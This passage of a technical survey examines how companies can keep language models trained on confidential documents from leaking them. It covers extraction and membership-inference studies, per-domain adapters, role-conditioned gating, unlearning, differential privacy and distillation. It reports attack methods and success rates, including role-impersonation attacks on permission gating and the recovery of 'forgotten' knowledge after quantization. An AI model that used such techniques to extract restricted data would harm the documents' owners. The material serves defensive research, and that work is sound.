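The companies have since released newer models, and the follow-up evidence is disputed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, from March 2026, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, tested them on books outside the fine-tuning data, and reported that a model could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper, who also worked on the study with Ahmed, argues that this figure is invalid. It includes matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 outputs for each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20 and 51 percent even though no output matched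 its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

The study did not include a control run on books published after the models' training, so nobody can tell how much of the coverage is coincidence. But it also found single passages of up to about 460 words, and Cooper accepts these as real extraction. He also considers it well established that fine-tuning on new data can bring out text from earlier training. A company should therefore treat permission to fine-tune its model as broader access than permission to ask it questions.

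### Success and failure are not symmetrical

Successful extraction, checked against suitable controls, proves that information flowed from the training data to the output. In terms of noninterference, the output would have been much less likely if the text had not been in the collection. However, the information may not have come from a particular document B. If B quotes a press release that is also on the web, a model may reproduce the quotation without having been trained on B.

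A failed extraction attempt proves only that the method used did not work, and another method may succeed. For example, the greedy test failed on most of the *Gatsby* passages that the near-verbatim test caught. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues say that a passage below the threshold in their own test supports no claim in either direction.

Even for a single method, a clean result leaves room for leaks. Suppose a tester tries n randomly chosen passages and extracts none. The highest success rate r that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, satisfies

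(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 failed extraction attempts, the true extraction rate could still be 0.3 percent. In a collection of a million passages, that would be 3,000 passages extractable by this method. The calculation doesn't cover other methods.

### The case that the risk is low

Models don't seem to reproduce most of their training text. Even the near-verbatim test found no match for more than 97 percent of the Wikipedia passages, and most attempts to extract text from commercial models recovered little.

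Membership inference results suggest the same conclusion. These attacks are usually measured by AUC, the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest attacks to models with up to a billion parameters. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models are trained on too much data for membership inference to be reliable on the average example.

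These results are good evidence that a model won't recite an ordinary web page seen among trillions of training tokens. They are much weaker evidence that it won't recite company documents it was fine-tuned on, because a fine-tuning set is small, often repetitive, and may be repeated several times during training.

An average can also hide leakage from individual documents. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.774 for its attack on Llama 3.1 70B with Asclepius, a set of synthetic clinical notes. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of notes from outside the training data, the attack detected 6.6 percent of the training notes, and an older attack detected 12.2 percent. Both attacks missed most training notes, but if half of the tested notes came from the training data, about 92 percent of the notes flagged by the older attack would be training notes. The low detection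 rate would not protect the patients described in those notes. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* likewise warns that an overall membership score can hide leakage concentrated in a few records.

A low average extraction rate could support a decision to declassify a model if the documents' owners accept the expected number of leaks. At the Wikipedia rate of 2.57 percent, 2,570 of 100,000 passages would be extractable. The average can't justify removing B's label, because it doesn't show whether B is one of those passages.

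Memorization researchers ignore matches shorter than 50 tokens because they would rather miss real cases than report false ones. Someone deciding whether Bob may use the model would rather have false alarms than missed cases, because a missed case is a leak. A launch date or the name of a takeover target takes only a few tokens, so a model could reveal it in every answer and still pass a 50-token test.

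## Separate weights for separate permissions

Ordinary training mixes A and B in the same weights, so Bob can't use only the part that comes from A. Tiwari and colleagues prevent this by giving each security domain its own adapter on top of a model trained only on public data. A security domain is a set of training documents that all have the same permitted readers. For m domains, the company trains m adapters instead of up to 2ᵐ models. One of their tests had 50 domains, which allow about 10¹⁵ combinations.

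For three domains A, B and P, Bob's questions go to the public model with the adapters for A and P. Carol's questions use the adapters for B and P, and Alice's use all three.

### Training, choosing and combining

Each adapter starts from the same frozen public weights θ₀ and learns from one domain's data d_j:

e_j = train(θ₀, d_j).

Tiwari and colleagues inserted a small block of trainable weights into each layer. Training a full copy of the model for each domain, instead of just these blocks, improved the results by at most 0.1 percent.

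At question time, the system has to choose among the permitted adapters. Running all of them is slow and can make the output worse. In a test with 50 permitted domains, using all the adapters with equal weight gave the worst predictions. The system therefore computes an average embedding v_j for each domain's text and an embedding v for the beginning of the user's text. It then picks the k adapters, usually three, with the highest values of

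cos(v, v_j) + λS_j.

Here S_j is the domain's share of the training examples this user may access, and λ controls how much that share counts. The second term favours large domains because their adapters are better trained. If the user states which domain the work belongs to, the system can instead look up how well each adapter predicted other text from that domain.

The last step combines the chosen adapters' predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted the text well so far. If p_j(x) is the probability that the model with adapter j gave to the preceding text x, the weight is

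w_j = p_j(x) / Σ p_i(x),

where the sum covers the chosen adapters. Suppose the preceding text was four times as likely with Bob's adapter for A as with his adapter for P. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the two adapters give the next word probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the combined probability is

0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.42.

The system can also average the adapters' weights and run the model once, which saves computation but predicts less well.

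### How a selector can leak

This design satisfies noninterference if every step uses only data that the audience may read. Replacing B with another text then changes neither the adapters for A and P nor how the system chooses and combines them, so the probabilities of Bob's answers stay the same. Keeping B's adapter switched off isn't enough, because B could still affect the other adapters or how the system uses them.

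Suppose the company trains a selector on all its documents, as developers usually do when one model contains several specialized parts. B discusses a project called Falcon in the style of a press release. The selector learns that text about Falcon belongs to B's adapter and, failing that, to P's. When Bob asks about Falcon, the system removes B's adapter from the list and turns the remaining scores into weights. With invented scores, the result could be:

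| Selector | Score of A | Score of P | Weights for Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without B | 2.0 | 1.0 | A 73%, P 27% |
| Trained with B | 0.5 | 1.5 | A 27%, P 73% |

B changes Bob's answer even though the answer comes only from adapters he may use. The label on the selector's weights is the join of the labels on all the data the selector was trained on.

Less obvious quantities can leak in the same way. If S_j were a domain's share of the whole company's training data, the size of B would affect which adapters Bob gets. Tiwari and colleagues avoid this by counting only accessible examples. Settings such as k and λ should also come from tests on public data.

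One of the paper's own selection methods appears to break the rule. To save time with many domains, it groups similar domains in advance and searches only the group closest to the question. It computes the centre of each group from the permitted domains alone, but forms the groups from all domains. A change in B could therefore move A and P into different groups, and Bob's answer would lose one of its adapters. The slower method, which compares the question with each permitted domain, doesn't have this problem. In the paper's measurements, it had no noticeable effect on total running time up to tens of thousands of domains.

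### Results with GPT-2 and OPT

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on two small language models that newer ones have long surpassed. They trained GPT-2 on 50 Reddit forums and OPT on 79 code repositories, treating each forum or repository as a domain, and tried hundreds of random sets of permissions. The table shows how much the design lowered perplexity compared with a model trained only on public data.

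| Model | Forum text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters, one domain permitted | 11.5% | not stated |
| Separate adapters, all domains permitted | 38% | 44–62% |
| One model trained on all domains | 48% | about 75% |

Separation therefore reduced quality somewhat, even for a user with access to everything. Averaging the adapters' weights reduced the improvement on forum text from 38 to 29 percent. Adapters from other domains were surprisingly useful. When a user could read many domains but not the one the text came from, the improvement was only slightly smaller.

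The design added at most 1.9 percent to the running time when three graphics processors ran the three adapters in parallel. However, that test chose adapters from 100 tokens of the user's text, while the accuracy tests used 10,000 by default. The system could recognize many forums from 128 tokens, but it needed as many as 8,000 for a few. An employee who types a one-line question may therefore get the wrong adapters unless the system can identify the project another way.

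### Larger models and the problem of combining

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with three to ten domains per data set. It compared three ways to serve someone with access to several domains. "Activate" runs the separate adapters together and averages their effects inside the model. "Merge" combines their weights beforehand. "Union" trains a new adapter on the combined data, which brings back the problem of up to 2ᵐ combinations.

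The main quality measure is the difference between a model's score with the right adapters and its score with the wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the difference in exact answers with two permitted domains was 0.20 for Activate, 0.18 for Merge and 0.59 for Union. Activate became almost useless beyond two domains and Merge also got worse with more domains, while Union continued to perform well beyond four.

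Jayaraman and colleagues also propose an audit that checks whether membership inference can identify which domain's adapter is active. In most cases it did so almost perfectly. The audit is a good way to detect a system loading the wrong adapter, but it would miss a document of Carol's that was misfiled in Bob's domain, because Bob's adapter would learn the document and still be distinguishable from Carol's. The protection depends on sorting the data correctly and loading only permitted adapters.

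Better merging formulas have not yet solved the interference. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested whether adapters interfere because their weight changes point in overlapping directions. A merging method that takes these directions into account had no consistent advantage over plain averaging, and the overlap predicted the results poorly. The team suspects that the adapters interact in the model's later, nonlinear computations.

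*AC-LoRA* stores each domain's adapter with the embeddings of its documents. It selects adapters by permission and by similarity to the question, and weights their outputs by the same similarity scores. Selection requires no training, so the leak in the Falcon example doesn't arise. The paper reports quality equal to or better than that of leading methods for mixing adapters. But an online summary of *AC-LoRA* describes a hint shown to users when an adapter they aren't permitted to use fits their question best. Like the missing results in a filtered search, this hint would reveal to Bob that a forbidden domain covers the subject.

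IBM offers a simpler version as open-source software. *Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes a gateway that checks the user's role before a request reaches the model and then loads one matching adapter. Users without permission get the public model. Loading one adapter at a time avoids interference but loses the benefit of combining domains.

### FlexOlmo

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these designs, with 37 billion parameters. It is meant for organizations that want to contribute to a common model without sharing their data. Each organization trains an "expert", a full copy of certain layers rather than a small adapter, alongside a frozen public expert. Using the same public expert each time keeps the new experts similar enough to work together later. Shi and colleagues trained seven experts, each with 50 billion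 tokens, on simulated private collections that included news, code and mathematics.

At each layer, a router selects which experts process a token by comparing the token's current representation with a vector r_i for each expert. Each vector starts as an average embedding of its expert's data, and further training adjusts it using the same data. No other part of the model depends on an expert's data, so deleting the expert and its vector removes that data from the model completely.

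An optional last step weakens this guarantee. It adjusts all the lists together, using public texts that a classifier selected for their resemblance to the private collections. The list for A may then depend on B, both through B's expert and through the choice of texts, so someone who later removes B would have to repeat the step without B. Skipping the step lowers the average score only slightly. Over 31 tasks, the average was 42.4 for the public model, 51.3 for the combined model without the step and 52.4 with it. The improvement from 42.4 to 52.4 is about 24 percent, although the paper's abstract gives 41 percent.

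An expert with separate weights can still reveal its training data to anyone who can use it. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and sampled ten continuations per document. They recovered 0.7 percent of the documents from the combined model and 1.6 percent from a model trained on the mathematics alone. They also recovered 0.1 percent from a model not trained on this data, so a few documents were predictable without it. An expert or adapter therefore needs the same label as its training data, and an organization that shares one is releasing some of that data.

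### Small domains

Seven experts or 79 repositories are few compared with the number of different reader lists in a large company. Many of these lists may cover only a handful of documents, too few to train a useful adapter. *DOMBA* (2024) found that, for this reason, training a separate model for each access level can greatly reduce quality.

Its alternative is to train two models on different parts of the restricted data and combine their predictions with an average that stays close to the lower one, such as the harmonic mean. If one model has memorized a secret and gives its next word a probability of 0.9, while the other gives it 0.001, the harmonic mean is

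2 · 0.9 · 0.001 / (0.9 + 0.001) ≈ 0.002.

Words that both models expect keep a high probability, so general knowledge from restricted documents survives. The method limits a secret's effect on the output but does not eliminate it, and it can't hide a secret that occurs in both parts.

### Facts that need two domains

Suppose document A records that the company is buying Falcon Ltd, and document B records that Falcon Ltd owns a factory in Leeds. Alice, who is allowed to read both, asks where the company will soon own a factory. Retrieval can put both documents in the model's context, but with separate adapters, no adapter's training data connects the two facts.

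*Position* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented facts. One adapter learned who was married to whom, and the other learned where the spouses lived. The combined model then had to say where a person's spouse lived. The table gives the range of results across six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, for a method that selects between the adapters as the model processes the text.

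| Training data of the two adapters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One kind of fact each | 1–9% |
| The same, plus two-step examples without reasoning in both | 1–12% |
| The same, plus two-step examples with written reasoning in one adapter | 9–35% |
| The same, plus two-step examples with written reasoning in both | 74–95% |

Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified one-layer model. Learning a fact changes the model's response to questions that resemble the training question. A two-step question partly resembles the training questions for both adapters, so both affect the output, and the result is a mixture of two one-step answers. The model never uses the first answer to work out the second.

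The extra examples used made-up names and places, unrelated to the facts in the test. A company could therefore give the same public examples to every adapter without changing any adapter's label. Someone has to know in advance what kinds of connections users will ask about, although the method still scored 43 to 92 percent when the examples involved partly different relationships, such as where a person studied. *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) extends the experiments to programming and to questions about history and geography. It concludes that combined adapters rely more on familiar patterns than on logically joining what they have learned.

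### One model that refuses by role

Another approach keeps all the knowledge in one shared model and makes the model's behaviour depend on who is asking. SudoLM, a 2024 method, trains a model to use restricted knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret key. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, adds a subtle, user-dependent signal to each question and trains the model to give sensitive information only when the signal marks an authorized user. Khan's *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* also uses a key, and scrambles the model's internal numbers just before it chooses a word. The correct key reverses the scrambling, and without it the system returns a message saying access is blocked.

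Newer methods leave the weights alone and change the numbers that the model computes while it processes a question. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces recognizably different internal numbers under different permissions. For each permission j, they average these numbers over sample questions to get an anchor c_j. When a user with permission p asks something, the system measures how far the current numbers h are from c_p. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, the system refuses. In between, it replaces h with

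h + α(c_p − h) − βΣ(c_j − h),

where the sum covers the permissions this user lacks. The formula moves h toward the permitted anchor and away from the others, with α and β setting the strength.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on questions for five company departments. The attackers pretended to have another role.

| Method | Restricted terms in answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
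| No permission rules | 2.5–4.7% | 89–92% |
| Rules in the prompt | 1.8–3.3% | 28–31% |
| Changing the internal numbers | 0.5–0.9% | 8.4–10.1% |

This is a large improvement over rules in the prompt, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88 percent. Running time was 10 to 25 percent longer than with no permission rules, and about 23 to 69 percent longer than with rules in the prompt.

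The first measure counts restricted terms, so it can miss a paraphrase. The experiment also used public models without training them on the departments' records. Its results are therefore better evidence of how well a model keeps to a department's point of view than of how well it withholds a document it has memorized.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, train a small correction for each permission. They found that permissions affect the model's internal numbers mostly in a few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80 percent of the variation, so the correction doesn't need to change the others. On medical records with four roles and four levels of access per role, between 0 and 2.5 percent of answers leaked restricted information. The restricted text was in the prompt, so if the record's fields had separate labels, a filter could have removed it before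 the model ran.

These methods can draw finer distinctions than a set of adapters, such as giving two employees different amounts of detail from the same record. Adding a role also doesn't require dividing the training data again. The methods could also catch some mistakes in a system that already restricts the model's data. However, they don't satisfy noninterference when the shared weights contain B, because Bob's answer comes from those weights whether or not it mentions B. Bob may also be able to infer from a refusal that his question touched on something restricted. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the correction or the scrambling. The leakage rates apply to the attacks tested, and a low rate doesn't change the label of the weights.

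### Withdrawing a permission or a document

With separate adapters, the work depends on what changes:

| Change | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Bob loses access to domain A | Stop loading A's adapter for him |
| The company must remove domain A | Delete its adapter and everything derived from it |
| The company must remove one document from A | Retrain A's adapter without the document |
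| One document in A gets different readers | Retrain the adapter it leaves and the one it joins |

The first change takes effect with the next question. The last change may be the most common in an office where people share individual files. Handling it is the main practical disadvantage of separate weights compared with retrieval, which needs only a new label.

Deleting an adapter removes its domain exactly because the other adapters never depended on it. In the earlier example of a single weight trained on all three documents, subtracting A's step did not remove A completely. If three adapters each start from zero and take one step on their own document, their sum is

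0.1a + 0.1b + 0.1p.

Deleting the first leaves 0.1b + 0.1p, exactly what the company would have had without A. The company must also delete merged adapters, adapters trained on a union of domains, the domain's average embedding and any backups. It must either delete or retrain a selector trained with A's data.

A shared model has no such part to delete. Retraining it without the document removes the document's influence exactly but is expensive, so researchers have developed approximate methods, called unlearning. A typical method trains the model further to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text, while also training it on other examples to preserve its general abilities. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the text, but its answers to test questions can't show whether the information is gone from the weights.

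Two results from 2024 suggest that much of the information often remains after unlearning. In one, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts and then fine-tuned the model on some of them. The model also recovered other facts from the set, which nobody could have inferred from the ones it was shown, and regained 88 percent of its earlier accuracy. These facts came from the model's original training. Deeb and Roger suggest that unlearning can look more robust for facts learned in later fine-tuning, so the figure might be lower for company documents learned at that stage.

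A team led by Zhiwei Zhang found that forgotten text can return without any new training. Companies often round a model's weights to 4 bits to save memory. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before rounding, and 83 percent after it. Unlearning had changed many weights so little that rounding undid the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5.

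An unlearning method that passes both tests might still fail a third. So if Carol withdraws B from a shared model, the model's weights should keep B's label until the company retrains them without B.

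## Differential privacy as a ground for release

Separate weights keep document B out of every answer Bob gets. A company that wants one model for everybody has to release weights that depend on B, so it needs a reason to believe the release is safe. Differential privacy provides one by proving a limit, valid against every attack, on how much any single contribution can change the trained model.

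### The definition

Take a training program M and two collections D and D′ that differ in one unit, for example in whether they include B. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The result here is the trained model. B's presence can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 2.7 for ε = 1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and 2,981 for ε = 8. The term δ allows for rare exceptions. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) advises setting δ below one divided by the number of units in the collection.

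Suppose B contains a random four-digit PIN that occurs nowhere else. With a model trained without B, an attacker guesses the PIN with probability 1/10,000. With a model trained on B, no attack can succeed with a probability above

e^ε / 10,000 + δ.

Leaving out δ, the upper limit on the chance of guessing the PIN in one try is 0.03 percent at ε = 1 and 30 percent at ε = 8. At ε = 10 the formula gives more than 100 percent, so it sets no limit. The definition allows up to ε / ln 2 bits of single-guess leakage, which at ε = 8 is about 11.5 of the PIN's 13.3 bits.

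### Clip, add noise, keep count

Private training changes the ordinary training step in two ways. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, writes the step as

θ′ = θ − η(Σ clip(g_d) + noise), where clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/L).

The program computes a separate gradient g_d for each example d in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than L. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σL to every weight.

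In the earlier model with a single weight, let the weight be 0 and let A, B and P be 5, 0.4 and −2. Their gradients are −5, −0.4 and 2. With L = 1, clipping turns these into −1, −0.4 and 1, which add up to −0.4. Without A, the sum would be 0.6. A can change the sum by at most 1, however unusual it is, and adding noise of about that size makes it hard to tell whether A was included.

Every step reveals a little more, so the program has to keep a running total. The simplest rule is to add up the ε of every step. Choosing batches at random lowers the total considerably, because a document has no effect on the steps that leave it out, and the attacker doesn't know which steps those were. Accounting software combines these effects into one figure for the whole run.

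The noise doesn't grow with the batch, so larger batches make it relatively smaller. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 text sequences. In the average gradient, the noise across all the weights had a length of only about 4 percent of the clipping limit.

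### From restricted documents to public weights

Wutschitz and colleagues treat differentially private training as a declassification step. The operator starts with public weights and trains them this way on restricted documents. If the operator considers the privacy guarantee sufficient, they label the new weights public instead of using the join of the labels on the original weights and the documents. Bob's answer then takes only the label of his question.

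The guarantee still holds after any computation on the released weights. Bob can ask a million questions or inspect the weights directly without weakening it, whereas the yes-or-no answers in Fides leak more with each question. Training again on the same documents, however, adds to the total privacy loss. Twelve monthly models with ε = 2 each come to ε = 24 under the simple rule of adding the values. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that a company that has used up its privacy budget can no longer use the old data to update the model. Giving each model a smaller ε makes the budget last longer but makes each model worse.

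With ε = δ = 0, the two probabilities in the definition must be equal. Wutschitz and colleagues note that this is equivalent to noninterference if all users may read the data they contribute. It also prevents the model from learning anything from the restricted documents. Changing one contribution at a time can turn any collection into any other, so if no single change affects the probabilities, the weights have the same distribution whatever the documents contain. The company could then have trained on public data alone, and any benefit from A and B requires permitting some leakage.

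Differential privacy assigns each document to the person who contributed it, while a label lists the people who may read it. Differentially private training does not use that list, so it gives a lunch menu the same protection as a merger plan.

### A secret in ten documents

A guarantee for one document weakens when several documents contain the same secret. If a program is (ε, δ)-private for one document, then for a group of k documents it is private with

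kε and k·e^(kε)·δ.

A guarantee of ε = 8 becomes ε = 80 for a secret that appears in ten documents. The factor e^80 is about 5.5 × 10³⁴, so the bound would be meaningful only for a secret with more than 115 random bits. A launch date or takeover target has far fewer. The new δ is also far above 1 for any usual starting value, which alone makes the guarantee meaningless.

For the four-digit PIN, the highest possible chance of a correct guess is:

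| Documents containing the PIN | ε = 0.1 per document | ε = 1 per document | ε = 8 per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011% | 0.027% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.016% | 1.5% | no limit |
| 10 | 0.027% | no limit | no limit |

The table leaves out δ, which stays negligible wherever a limit appears if it starts at 10⁻¹⁰.

A tighter analysis would not lower the figure of 80. Ganesh worked out exact group guarantees for private training and uses k times ε as a lower limit on the true value. This applies to the worst case, in which an attacker sees the weights after every step. An attacker who sees only the final model may learn much less, but a company that counts on this is relying on an assumption rather than on the proof.

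Company secrets often appear in ten or more documents, counting emails, minutes and drafts. Wutschitz and colleagues warn that removing duplicates is imperfect and leaves different users' data correlated.

### What counts as one unit

The unit of protection can matter more than ε. Many studies protect one training example, which may be only part of a document. If software cuts a long report into ten sequences, the guarantee for a secret that appears in all ten has ten times the stated ε.

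Protecting all of a person's data together is stronger. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on the emails of the company Enron. The average sender had 13.2 messages in the training data and the most prolific had 5,049, so a guarantee per message would protect these people very unequally. One remedy is to keep at most k messages per sender and set the noise for a group of k. With k = 10 and a small GPT-2 model, perplexity was:

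| ε per sender | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 31.5 |
| 8 | 28.5 |
| No privacy | 19.5 |

Another method samples whole users and clips each user's average gradient. It did slightly better at ε = 1 and slightly worse at ε = 8.

Protecting senders still doesn't protect what others write about them. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a stricter version that assigns each email to its sender and all its recipients, then selects emails so that no one is assigned more than a fixed number. This can discard a lot of data. If the limit is one email per person, selecting a single message to all staff excludes every other email.

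Even then, if ten colleagues each write about the same merger, the guarantee for the merger weakens from ε = 8 to ε = 80. The ideal unit would be the secret itself, but Ponomareva and colleagues consider this currently unrealistic because software would have to recognize what is secret and where it begins and ends. A company could instead protect a whole project or department as one unit. But private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units, and few companies have that many projects.

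### VaultGemma and its memorization tests

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's data mixture included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. The group rule gives a bound of ε = 14 for a sequence that appears seven times.

The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary model of similar size and with GPT-2, from 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

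| Model | ARC-E (easy science questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues estimate that training with differential privacy sets a model back by roughly five years of progress. They also prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples. It never reproduced the text that followed, even approximately, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy did so for some samples.

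Diwan, Wang and Alabi suspected that random samples would miss the passages most likely to be memorized, so in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* they tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them verbatim, against 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on the same data mixture without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 percent. Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, though exact continuations of 50 tokens are hard to explain otherwise.

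The result doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is weak for text with many copies. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact found in only one sequence but can generally provide a fact found in many. This is the wrong distinction for a company, because the model may learn a secret that appears in a hundred emails and miss a harmless public fact written down once.

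### The cost in facts

Google now promotes the same software for fine-tuning on companies' own data, as Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, describes. But facts are often what a company wants its model to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen before. The unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. The model then wrote articles on given titles, and an automated checker measured the percentage of correct claims:

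| Training | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

On AI, where most of the subjects were new to the model, training at ε = 8 brought no measurable gain. In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those it saw 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Text repeated too often for the guarantee to cover therefore doesn't always leak. VaultGemma evidently did retain repeated text at ε = 2, but that is compatible with the GPT-2 result because VaultGemma trained on far more data with much larger batches.

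### Releasing private text instead of weights

A company can also use a privately trained model to write artificial emails or support requests and release only that text. The text has the same guarantee as the model that wrote it, however much the model writes, and the company may use it to train other models. People can also read a sample of the text before its release, which they can't do with weights. Ponomareva and colleagues find that private fine-tuning gives the best text when there is enough data and computing power. They still recommend removing names and numbers from the original data first, because a secret shared by several units has weaker protection here too.

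For reports on a large collection, a few noisy counts may be enough. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a way to summarize complaints and conversations using private measurements of a fixed list of concepts. The method first combines each user's records and limits their total effect, so a person with a thousand complaints gets the same privacy guarantee as a person with one. Telling a language model to leave out identifying details gives no such guarantee.

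### Who decides that ε is small enough

Ponomareva and colleagues call the privacy guarantee strong at ε ≤ 1 and reasonable at ε ≤ 10, and consider values above 10 close to meaningless without other evidence. These tiers assume that the unit of privacy is a person or something equivalent. Wutschitz and colleagues leave the choice of ε to the operator and say that it depends on the application and the data.

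Whether a factor of e^8 is acceptable depends on how easily someone could guess the secret, how many documents repeat it, and how much harm its disclosure would do. People have to make that decision, because a label system can't compute it from the labels as it can a join. The system can then enforce the decision, for instance by refusing a training run that would exceed the agreed privacy budget. As with any declassification, the documents' owners have to agree, not just the team that wants to launch the model.

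The owners also need to know more than the value of ε. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi et al., 2026) reports membership inference attacks on privately fine-tuned models. On Enron emails at ε = 8, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, depending on which weights were trained. Some of the scores look too high, since a fair test at ε = 0.1 should give an AUC close to 0.5, but a few results reached about 0.8. The attack may partly have picked up differences between the training texts and the texts left out of training.

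The stated ε can also be wrong. Many programs shuffle the data and work through it in order, but calculate ε as if each batch were drawn independently at random. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the true ε can then be up to four times the reported one. An attack on planted secrets can reveal such errors, and it gives owners a more concrete idea of the risk than ε does.

### Where differential privacy fits best

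The case for differential privacy is strongest for a service with millions of users, such as a phone keyboard that learns new words and phrases from what people type. No one is allowed to read every user's messages, so the join of the messages' labels allows no readers. A separate adapter for each user would learn too little from that user's messages alone, and retrieval can't show one user another's messages. Without some form of declassification, the service would have to rely on public text, which may not resemble what its users write.

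Protecting each user as a unit also fits the data here, because the software can group text by account and most secrets occur in the messages of one person or a few. If a family of five discusses an illness, a guarantee of ε = 1 per user becomes ε = 5 for the family as a group, which is weaker but still a limit. With millions of users, the batches can be large enough to make the noise tolerable. The goal is to learn what many people have in common, which private training preserves best.

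## Distillation from teacher to student

A company that can't release a model trained on confidential documents may want to release a smaller model that imitates it. Companies distill models mainly to save computing power, since a small student can often do most of what its teacher does. Some researchers have also proposed distillation as a privacy measure, because the student can learn from the teacher without seeing the teacher's training data.

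### Answers or probabilities

In hard distillation, the teacher writes answers to a set of prompts, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. Anyone who can put questions to the teacher can do this. Soft distillation requires more access, because the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every token in its vocabulary. The teacher computes a score z_i for each token i and converts the scores to probabilities:

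P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T).

A higher temperature T makes the probabilities more even. At each position in the text, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ P_teacher(i) · log(P_teacher(i) / P_student(i)),

which is zero when student and teacher agree on every token. Suppose the teacher is completing a sentence about a launch date and gives three months the scores 6, 3 and 1:

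| Month | Hard distillation | Soft, T = 1 | Soft, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 100% | 94.7% | 76.6% |
| June | 0% | 4.7% | 17.1% |
| July | 0% | 0.6% | 6.3% |

With hard distillation, the student learns only that the answer is May. With soft distillation, it also learns how the teacher ranks the other months, and a higher temperature gives that ranking more weight. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities for each position.

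### The label of a student

The student's weights depend on everything that went into their training, so their label is the join

ℓ(student) = ℓ(starting weights) ∩ ℓ(teacher) ∩ ℓ(prompts) ∩ ℓ(other training data).

A teacher trained on A and B has the label {Alice}, and so does its student, even if every prompt is public and the student never sees either document. Prompts taken from B would give the student B's label even if the teacher were public. A safety filter can have the same effect. If the company deletes the teacher's answers that resemble B, then B affects which answers remain.

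This rule doesn't measure how much of B reaches the student, and experiments on that question have produced conflicting results.

### Students that train on the same documents

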